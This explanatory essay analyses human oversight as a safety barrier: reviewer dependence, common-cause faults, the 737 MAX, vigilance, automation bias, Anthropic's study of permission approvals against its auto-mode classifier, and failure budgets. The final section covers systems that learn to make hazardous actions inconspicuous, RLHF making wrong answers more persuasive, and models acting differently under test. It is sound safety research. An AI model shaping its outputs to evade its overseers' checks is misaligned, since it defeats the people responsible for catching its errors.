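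Suppose a plant has ten hazardous commands a year, and its manager hopes to meet the human budget of 0.01 with two people who each miss one command in ten. They just meet the budget if their errors are independent. Under high dependence, harm occurs 10 × 0.01 × 0.055 = 0.0055 times a year, more than five times the target. Even under low dependence, the rate of harm exceeds the target.

Better training for the second reviewer would hardly help. Under high dependence, cutting the reviewer's own HEP from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the joint miss probability only from 0.055 to 0.051, because most of the remaining misses are repeated errors. Reducing the dependence from high to low lowers the joint probability to 0.015, even with no improvement in skill. The manager should therefore start by changing how the reviewers work together. For example, the second reviewer could decide before seeing the first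 reviewer's decision or consult different instruments.

An analyst choosing a dependence level considers factors such as how close together two actions are in time and place and whether the same people perform both. The choice still requires much judgement. Two people who never communicate can still be dependent. The pair who shared the same hard commands had a conditional miss probability of 0.18, between THERP's low and moderate levels. Separating the reviewers would prevent copying, but they would still find the same commands hard.

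The levels are also widely spaced. Moving from moderate to high dependence more than doubles the joint miss probability in the table, with no level in between. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that THERP does not cover the range of possible dependence consistently. The scheme also has no level for negative dependence, as when a colleague's mistake makes the next person more careful. THERP explains how to assess dependence between the steps of one task but gives no guidance for separate tasks, where analysts often apply the formulas anyway. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park aim to improve the equations.

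In the NRC's IDHEAS family of methods, the analyst asks how the first error changes the situation for the next person, instead of choosing a level. If the overseer wrongly approves a command and records it as checked, the second reviewer may have less time and a misleading record to work from. The analyst enters those conditions as performance-shaping factors and recalculates the second HEP. This takes longer, but designers can use the analysis to see what to change.

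### Common causes in oversight

A single fault can also defeat a person and a machine together, however different their abilities. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, separates the common cause from the remaining failures of two barriers. If the common cause defeats both barriers with probability c, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities p and q, then:

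P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × p × q

For the interlock and the overseer, p × q is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. A common cause present on one demand in a thousand would double the joint failure probability to 0.002. Making the overseer more attentive could not then bring the probability below 0.001, because the common cause alone would contribute that much, which is the whole target.

Shared sensors are the most obvious source of dependence between human and machine failures. Suppose that the controller, the interlock, the alarm and the overseer's screen all take the vessel's pressure from one transmitter, and it sticks at a low reading. The controller adds more feed to raise the pressure. Because the reading is within limits, the interlock does not trip, the alarm stays silent and the screen looks normal. If the transmitter sticks once in a hundred years, and each such fault leads to a burst, this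 fault alone causes bursts ten times as often as the target allows. The faulty transmitter also causes the overpressure that the safeguards are meant to stop, so the correct fault tree has a path straight from the sensor to the burst, with no credit for any safeguard.

Reviewers who use different instruments can still rely on the same information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, analyse decisions that need approval from several reviewers, who may be AI agents, checking programs or people. They find the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve a bad action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three of them rely on the same out-of-date measurements, that number is one.

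He and Yu prove that adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals can't raise the minimum number of faults that would cause a wrong approval, since the original three can still approve the action. Using different AI models doesn't help either if they all read the same corrupted data. The count also depends on how far back the analyst traces the reviewers' dependencies. Two reviewers who query separate services may appear to need two faults, but if both services draw on one database, a single fault there can mislead both. Finding such a link can lower the credit given to a group of reviewers but never raise it.

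These are structural results, which He and Yu check with simulations, and they do not measure how often real reviewers are misled. A reviewer who receives bad data might still notice that something is wrong, so the count is a cautious guide to how many separate faults a system can withstand, not a miss probability.

An overseer is especially vulnerable to error when the supervised system also produces the evidence about its own behaviour. Suppose the controller displays a short explanation with each command, such as "opening valve 4 because tank B is empty". If the controller has wrongly concluded that tank B is empty, that mistake makes the command hazardous and also makes the overseer less likely to catch it, because the explanation makes the command look sensible.

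The effect on the budget can be large. Suppose that one hazardous command in five comes from a misreading of this kind, which the screen repeats. If the overseer misses 90% of those and 4% of the rest, the overall miss probability is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.212

The overseer's estimated human error probability (HEP) of 0.04 assumed that the display was working properly. An analyst could confirm that estimate in drills that inserted hazardous commands while the controller and its display were working properly, but it would still be off by a factor of five for real faults.

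*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that differ in what they measure or in their technology, signal paths, means of acting or power supplies. An overseer could, for example, check a pressure gauge that the controller does not use, or phone a colleague at the tank who can look inside. But the check also has to be good enough and quick enough. The colleague's answer is independent of the controller, but it gives no protection if it arrives after the valve has opened.

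### The 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show how an assumption about human response can fail when the same fault affects the machine and the crew. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a 737 MAX 8 flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing 157. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined how Boeing had assessed the system involved. Its safety recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01, 2019), is the main source for what follows.

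The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS operated in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor showed that the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. A reading from one of the two sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading remained high.

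Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS wrongly moved the stabilizer, up to the limit of its authority. It classified this hazard in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and means that the failure could reduce control or redundancy or increase the crew's workload. The classification determined how reliable the equipment had to be. On the FAA's scale, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

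The "major" rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing used these four assumptions, which it told the NTSB were based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the flight controls in the usual way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering the failure does not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce any increased force on the controls, for example by adjusting the trim.
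- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for dealing with the failure.

Boeing applied such assumptions to flight controls on all of its models. They fit the FAA's rule that a manufacturer may count a verified crew action as accomplished. Here, though, the assumed response both removed a human failure probability from the calculation and lowered the severity rating, which relaxed the requirements on the machine.

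Boeing tested pilots' response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the force on the control column. When Boeing expanded the role of MCAS at low speeds in 2016, it repeated the pilot evaluation and kept the same classification.

The tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the fault that might cause it. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying the response to an MCAS activation, whatever its cause. But a false angle-of-attack reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The simulator sessions included none of these warnings, and neither did the part of the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

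On the Lion Air accident flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker began during take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over about six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

A different crew had flown the aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They also countered several movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once. He switched it off for the rest of the flight, and the aircraft landed safely.

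After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to recognise the effects of a false reading and to leave the electric trim off. On the Ethiopian flight four months later, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS made another nose-down movement.

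The crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. None of them began the runaway stabilizer procedure as soon as the stabilizer first moved. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

In a fault tree, the faulty sensor belonged under both inputs to an AND gate, because it triggered MCAS and also created conditions in which pilots were more likely to respond late or wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots mishandle one stabilizer movement in a hundred when it occurs alone, but one in five when false warnings accompany it. If every unwanted movement comes from a faulty sensor, a calculation based on the test without warnings would underestimate the probability of an accident by a factor of twenty. Measuring the one-in-a-hundred figure more accurately in a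 simulator would not have corrected this error, because Boeing's fault tree needed the failure rate with false warnings present.

Three flights are too few to estimate the true miss probability, especially since investigators chose them because of the accidents. They also do not isolate the effect of the alerts. The NTSB notes that design, training, operations and pilots' earlier experience can all affect a response, and it relied on preliminary accident reports. Besides a better estimate of pilot error, another remedy would have been to require two sensors to agree, which would have prevented a single false reading from activating MCAS.

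NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots on the 737 MAX, taking account of every alert that might accompany a failure, and to require the same of manufacturers of other large airliners. Where pilots might not respond as a manufacturer had assumed, the manufacturer should change the design, procedures or training. The FAA should also alert foreign regulators. Over the longer term, the NTSB wanted validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and FAA rules requiring their use. It also wanted standards for cockpit systems that help a crew identify the most urgent action, and a requirement to install such systems.

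The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 under a directive that required new software. MCAS now compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It can act only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone. A single false reading can therefore no longer both move the stabilizer and distract the crew, but a faulty sensor can still produce false warnings.

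Congress dealt with the warnings separately. A December 2020 law barred the FAA, after a two-year grace period, from certifying new airliners without an alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first. In 2022 Congress exempted designs already under review, including two more versions of the 737 MAX. In return, it required the 737 MAX to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

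The FAA's rule on verified crew actions remains in place. Whether verification would catch another case like MCAS depends on whether testers reproduce the underlying fault, with all the alerts it would set off, or only the movement the crew has to correct.

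## How reliable are people when their job is to watch automation?

An overseer can become worse at catching hazardous commands even if the controller, interlock and display stay the same. Attention fades over hours of watching a screen where nothing happens. Over months of watching a controller that is nearly always right, the overseer learns to check it less often and loses practice at the job the controller does. The overseer's miss probability depends on how often the controller goes wrong, but none of SPAR-H's eight performance-shaping factors measures this.

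### Rare hazards

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. Within about half an hour they began to miss more of the double steps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used such findings to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

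Mackworth's double steps lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that doctors screening X-rays have an easier task in this respect, because each image stays in view until they move on. An overseer with 20 minutes to examine a command has a similar advantage. But people also miss rare targets in images that stay in view.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, much as a baggage screener looks for knives. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of tools they missed rose fourfold when the proportion of pictures containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained people, such as radiologists and US airport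 screeners, and in drivers watching for road hazards.

People may do much worse when targets are very rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 prohibited items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap, since a player who has hardly ever seen an item may not know what it looks like. An overseer who sees one hazardous command a year has the same problem.

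Inattention is only one possible cause. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests they want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, explains why they might. Suppose that every command gives the overseer some impression of danger. For safe commands, this impression is normally distributed around 0, and for hazardous ones around 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The overseer cancels any command that scores above a threshold. If half the commands are hazardous, a threshold of 1.5 produces the fewest errors, and the overseer misses 6.7% of hazardous commands and cancels 6.7% of safe ones. If only one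 command in a hundred is hazardous, the threshold with the fewest errors is:

1.5 + ln(99) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.03

At this threshold, the overseer misses 51% of hazardous commands but cancels only about 0.1% of safe ones. The total error rate falls from 6.7% of commands to 0.6%. An overseer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss about half the hazards, even when fully attentive.

The threshold should stay at 1.5 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But at that threshold the overseer would cancel about seven safe commands for every hazardous one caught, and few plant managers would tolerate that for long.

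### Complacency, or sensible economy?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), describes automation complacency as a failure of monitoring that occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automated engine monitor. The volunteers noticed far fewer of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The difficulty in noticing failures disappeared when watching the monitor was the only task.

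Automation bias affects the decision itself. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as some mammogram readers may have done when the computer marked nothing. An error of commission means following wrong advice despite evidence against it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not.

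Bad advice can lower people's accuracy more than good advice raises it. In a randomised study that Stein cites, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone. Having a controller explain its commands may therefore not be enough to help an overseer much when those commands are wrong.

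In a 2000 paper, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". An operator watching several instruments has to divide attention among them, and should give little to one that almost never fails. Even an operator who does this perfectly will miss some failures. They argued that a missed failure therefore does not show complacency unless the researcher also shows that the operator checked less often than was optimal.

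Suppose that checking a command takes the overseer away from other work for one minute, that a check always catches a hazardous command, and that missing one does as much harm as losing 2,000 minutes of that work. If one command in 1,000 is hazardous, each check saves two minutes on average, so it is worth making. If a better controller reduces the proportion to one in 10,000, each check saves only 0.2 minutes on average but still takes one minute. An overseer with exactly the plant's priorities would then stop checking, and the probability of missing a hazardous command would rise from 0 to 1.

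This account explains infrequent checking well. It explains the pilots' behavior less well, because they did not need to look for evidence that the alert was false. Research on rewards also supports it only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, so they do respond to how much they lose by missing a target. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

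The right remedy depends on whether overseers are careless or sensible. If they check too little because they are inattentive, better working conditions may help. If they are correctly judging how to divide their time, the manager has to make checks quicker and easier or give them less competing work, and a reminder to stay alert will achieve little. There may also be a conflict of interest, because the overseer has to spend time and effort on every check, while much of the harm from a burst would fall on the plant's neighbours.

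### Skills that go unused

Bainbridge's best-known irony is that designers automate a task because people do it imperfectly, then expect a person to take over when something unusual happens and the automation fails. The task demands the most skill at that point, and the person has had little chance to practise it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection, the kind of tool in the mammogram trial, is now available for colonoscopies too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors who use AI perform worse without it. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced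 such a tool.

In unassisted procedures, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the change and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If adenomas were equally common in both groups of patients, the doctors' chance of finding one fell by about 21%. A doctor who used to miss 20% of patients with adenomas would then miss about 37%.

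Nobody assigned the patients to the two groups at random, so a seasonal change or a different mix of cases could explain some of the fall.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

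| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a modest loss of skill is still possible. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and doctors may also have improved over time for reasons unrelated to the tool.

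Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that would reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore be a habit of looking less thoroughly that fades once the tool is gone. This would reassure a hospital that wants to abandon its AI, but it would not help the controller's overseer, who, like the Polish doctors, works with the automation every day and must do without its help on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

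### A test with 1,053 people

Software developers now oversee automation many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, can run commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 97%.

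A high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive, since most commands are safe. To find out how many dangerous commands people approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on projects created for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the evaluation concerned permission requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

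Anthropic ran the same commands past the classifier in its "auto mode", an AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

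| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, about 100 commands (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053) would have gotten past both. The actual number was 110, which is consistent with a positive covariance between their failures. Those 10 extra misses remove most of the benefit of adding a person, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, instead of the 16 or so expected under independence.

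A person placed behind this classifier would therefore have had a miss probability of 110 ÷ 116, or about 0.95, instead of the testers' overall 0.86. The classifier alone let through 11.0% of dangerous commands, and adding the testers would have reduced that to 10.4%. If each tester counts as a separate trial, the 95% confidence interval for the miss probability is about 0.89 to 0.98. If many testers saw the same few commands, the real uncertainty is greater. Even the lower end is far above the budget of 0.1 for the controller's overseer.

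Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline fits both the vigilance decrement and the idea that people learn from a run of harmless requests that checking is a waste of time. But each tester saw only one swapped command, so the early and late rates come from different testers, and those who reached 50 requests may have included more people who click quickly.

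Anthropic designed the study and sells the product, so it had a commercial reason to show that users could safely do without the interruptions. The testers were not risking their own code. Anthropic did not publish how often they refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell how much of the result comes from a high threshold for refusing and how much from an inability to recognise danger. The testers also reviewed commands that the classifier had not filtered. Someone reviewing only the commands it had passed would see far fewer dangerous ones and might trust them all, which could raise the miss probability above 0.95.

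Real users might do better than the study's testers. Anthropic examined the classifier's misses on real actions and found that it had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asked Claude Code to "clean up" some work knows whether that meant deleting it, while a tester with an invented project has much less of this knowledge. People and the classifier might therefore have fewer misses in common in actual use than they did in the study.

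Anthropic's data from real use also favour the classifier, though less decisively. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It wrote in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, but the study has no separate result for such people.

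Many users have also reduced their own role. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users in the rest performed like the testers, the overall miss probability without the classifier would be:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.864 ≈ 0.90

An analyst who studied only people responding to requests would not count the sessions in which there was nobody to respond.

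### A better machine and a worse overseer

Safety calculations usually count a more reliable machine as a straightforward gain. Suppose the plant replaces its original controller, which issued ten hazardous commands a year, with one that issues only one. If the interlock's PFD stays at 0.01 and the overseer's miss probability at 0.1, harm falls tenfold and the plant meets its target of 0.001 a year. The table shows what happens if, as hazards become rarer, the overseer misses a larger share of them.

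| Hazardous commands per year | Overseer's miss probability | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

The third row uses the fourfold increase in misses from Wolfe and colleagues, and the last uses the miss probability of people behind Anthropic's classifier. Both rows are illustrations, since neither study involved a tenfold change in a machine's reliability. In general, if the machine fails k times less often and the overseer's miss probability rises by a factor of m, the system becomes k ÷ m times safer.

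The value of m can vary widely. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, targets became 50 times rarer and misses four times as likely, so the number of missed targets would still fall by a factor of 12.5. In the baggage game, the number would barely fall. If an item appears 140 times in 10,000 bags and players miss 8% of them, they miss about 11. If the item becomes ten times rarer and players miss 73%, they still miss about 10. This comparison assumes that the two groups of items differ only in frequency. Other prohibited items in the game also stayed common, so results could be better or worse in a plant where every kind of hazard is rare.

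A miss probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how much harm an overseer's decline can do. An overseer who starts at 0.1 can at worst cancel out a tenfold improvement in the machine, but one who starts lower can more than cancel it out. For example, if a controller issues ten hazardous commands a year and the overseer misses 4% of them, 0.4 a year get through. If a new controller issues only one a year but the overseer has stopped looking, that one gets through, and the plant is two and a half times as dangerous as before.

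At the same time, the overseer's failure budget moves in the wrong direction, rising from 0.01 with ten hazardous commands a year to 0.1 with one. The designer therefore requires less of the overseer, which seems safe, just as the evidence for the overseer's earlier performance stops being valid. A NASA presentation describes a similar trade-off, in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

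### Restoring performance

Some of these losses are reversible. In the 1993 engine-monitor experiment, volunteers noticed the failures when they had nothing else to do, so reducing an overseer's other duties may help. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy later had volunteers take over the monitoring task from the automation for a short period in the middle of a session, and the volunteers detected more automation failures afterwards. Overseers at a plant could likewise run the process manually from time to time, where that is safe.

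Overseers can also benefit from a chance to change their minds. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer, and many of the misses disappeared. The searchers had seen the target but had answered "absent" too quickly out of habit. A short delay between approving a command and executing it, with a button to withdraw approval, would catch such errors, but it would not help an overseer who never noticed the hazard.

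Most other remedies for missed rare targets have not worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including making searchers respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done. Searchers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would if they had lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

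Stein reports that exposing pilots to deliberate automation failures in training reduces their uncritical reliance on automation more than warning them about failures does. Stein also cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while following procedures alone did not have the same effect. Adding colleagues may not help, because teams in one experiment were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

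The number and type of decisions matter too. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, so users do not necessarily read them better, but the rejections show that these users do not approve everything by reflex. An overseer who judged a few consequential plans a day might catch more hazards than one who approved hundreds of valve movements, if the hazards were visible in the plans.

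A plant can also insert known hazards into ordinary work to measure and improve performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* scattered known targets through a search for rare ones and gave feedback after each response, which led searchers to miss fewer of the rare targets. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

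The benefit of probe trials is also narrow. When people searched for two kinds of rare target, they improved most on the kind that appeared more often in the probes. An overseer who practises only on commands that would overfill a tank may be no better at catching a command that opens the wrong valve.

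## What happens to the budget when the system adapts to its overseers?

The overseers in these studies became worse at catching errors while the automation stayed the same, but automation can change too, often because of what its overseers accepted or rejected. Engineers who correct a system remove the errors that people noticed and leave the rest. Training on human approval rewards whatever looks right to the person judging, even when it is wrong. A system that could model its overseers might choose when and how to act so that they were unlikely to stop it. Researchers have reported that some AI models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

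As with the plant's change of software, each of these mechanisms can change the miss probability without any change in the overseer.

### Correction

Of the one hazardous command that the controller issues in an average year, let 0.9 be conspicuous and 0.1 inconspicuous. The overseer misses 5% of the conspicuous ones and 55% of the inconspicuous ones, so the overall miss probability is:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

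If these figures include failures of the alarm, the overseer exactly meets the budget of 0.1.

The plant's engineers want to make the controller safer, so they study the hazardous commands that the overseer has cancelled. In an average year the overseer cancels 0.855 conspicuous commands and 0.045 inconspicuous ones, so 19 out of 20 commands they study are conspicuous. They find the causes and make conspicuous hazardous commands a hundred times rarer. Inconspicuous ones, which they hardly ever see, remain as common as before.

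The last column of the table shows what would happen if the inconspicuous commands also became three times as common.

| | Before correction | After correction | After correction, with inconspicuous commands tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous commands per year | 1.000 | 0.109 | 0.309 |
| Miss probability | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Stopped by the overseer per year | 0.900 | 0.054 | 0.144 |
| Not stopped per year | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.165 |
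| Harm per year, with an interlock PFD of 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0017 |

The correction is worth making because it reduces hazardous commands by 89% and those that get past the overseer by 45%. But an engineer who still used the old miss probability of 0.10 would expect both to fall by 89% and would underestimate harm by a factor of five.

With only 0.109 hazardous commands a year, the overseer's budget has risen to 0.92, so this plant still meets its target despite a miss probability of 0.51. The calculation is optimistic about the overseer, however, because it ignores people's tendency to check less as hazards become rarer.

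In the last column, 65% more hazardous commands get past the overseer than before the correction, and the plant misses its target. This could happen if engineers fix a symptom but not its cause. Suppose the controller sometimes overfills a tank by opening a valve fully, which overseers notice at once. Limiting how far the valve can open would prevent that command, but the controller might then overfill the tank slowly, through small adjustments that each look routine.

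Removing a conspicuous hazardous command prevents 0.05 misses on average, and adding an inconspicuous one causes 0.55. The correction therefore increases misses overall if more than one in eleven of the removed commands (0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%) come back in an inconspicuous form. In the last column, about 22% of them have come back.

The plant's records could hide the problem, because the overseer cancels 84% fewer commands than before the correction. A manager who judged the controller by its cancelled commands would report a large improvement while harm was rising. Engineers need examples of hazardous commands that the overseer approved, perhaps from a review of past commands by people with more time and information than the overseer had.

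### Training on approval

Instead of studying cancelled commands, engineers could train the controller directly on the overseer's decisions, rewarding it for each command the overseer approves. Suppose that overseers approve 99% of safe commands, 55% of inconspicuous hazardous ones and 5% of conspicuous hazardous ones. Safe commands are rewarded most often, so a controller with enough information to identify them should learn to issue them. A controller without that information can still increase its reward by making hazardous commands less conspicuous, because overseers approve the inconspicuous ones eleven times as often. Training could then produce the tripling in the table even if nobody intended it.

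Approval training could also change the explanation that accompanies a command. A more convincing explanation would raise the overseer's miss probability even if the controller issued the same commands as before.

Chatbot developers have long used a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect.

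Their models were small even by the standards of the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests of their own.

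The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. They saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training |
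|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the evaluators' miss probability, which Wen and colleagues calculated only from tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Unlike the increase with the corrected controller, this increase therefore does not come from a different mix of tasks. Training made wrong outputs on the same tasks more convincing and barely improved the models' accuracy.

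Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had hoped to build on this work, but found serious problems in its code. They describe these problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post published through the machine learning conference ICLR. In the question-answering task, the reward models did not receive the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The model in training received only a short piece from the beginning. Chandna and colleagues had another AI model compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to choose the right answer.

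The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not reward it for correct answers. In a rerun of the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It was like a controller that cannot tell safe commands from hazardous ones and can only improve how they look.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

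Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but one of their own tests does not fit that explanation. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was barely above chance, yet it no longer fell as the reward increased. The newer model or the added reasoning must account for some of the difference, but they lacked the compute to separate the two.

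They also did not rerun the original study's training with the task-specific reward model or for programming, though they found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers. They did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' information was limited by design, since human evaluators also work with limited information, but the original paper does not mention this.

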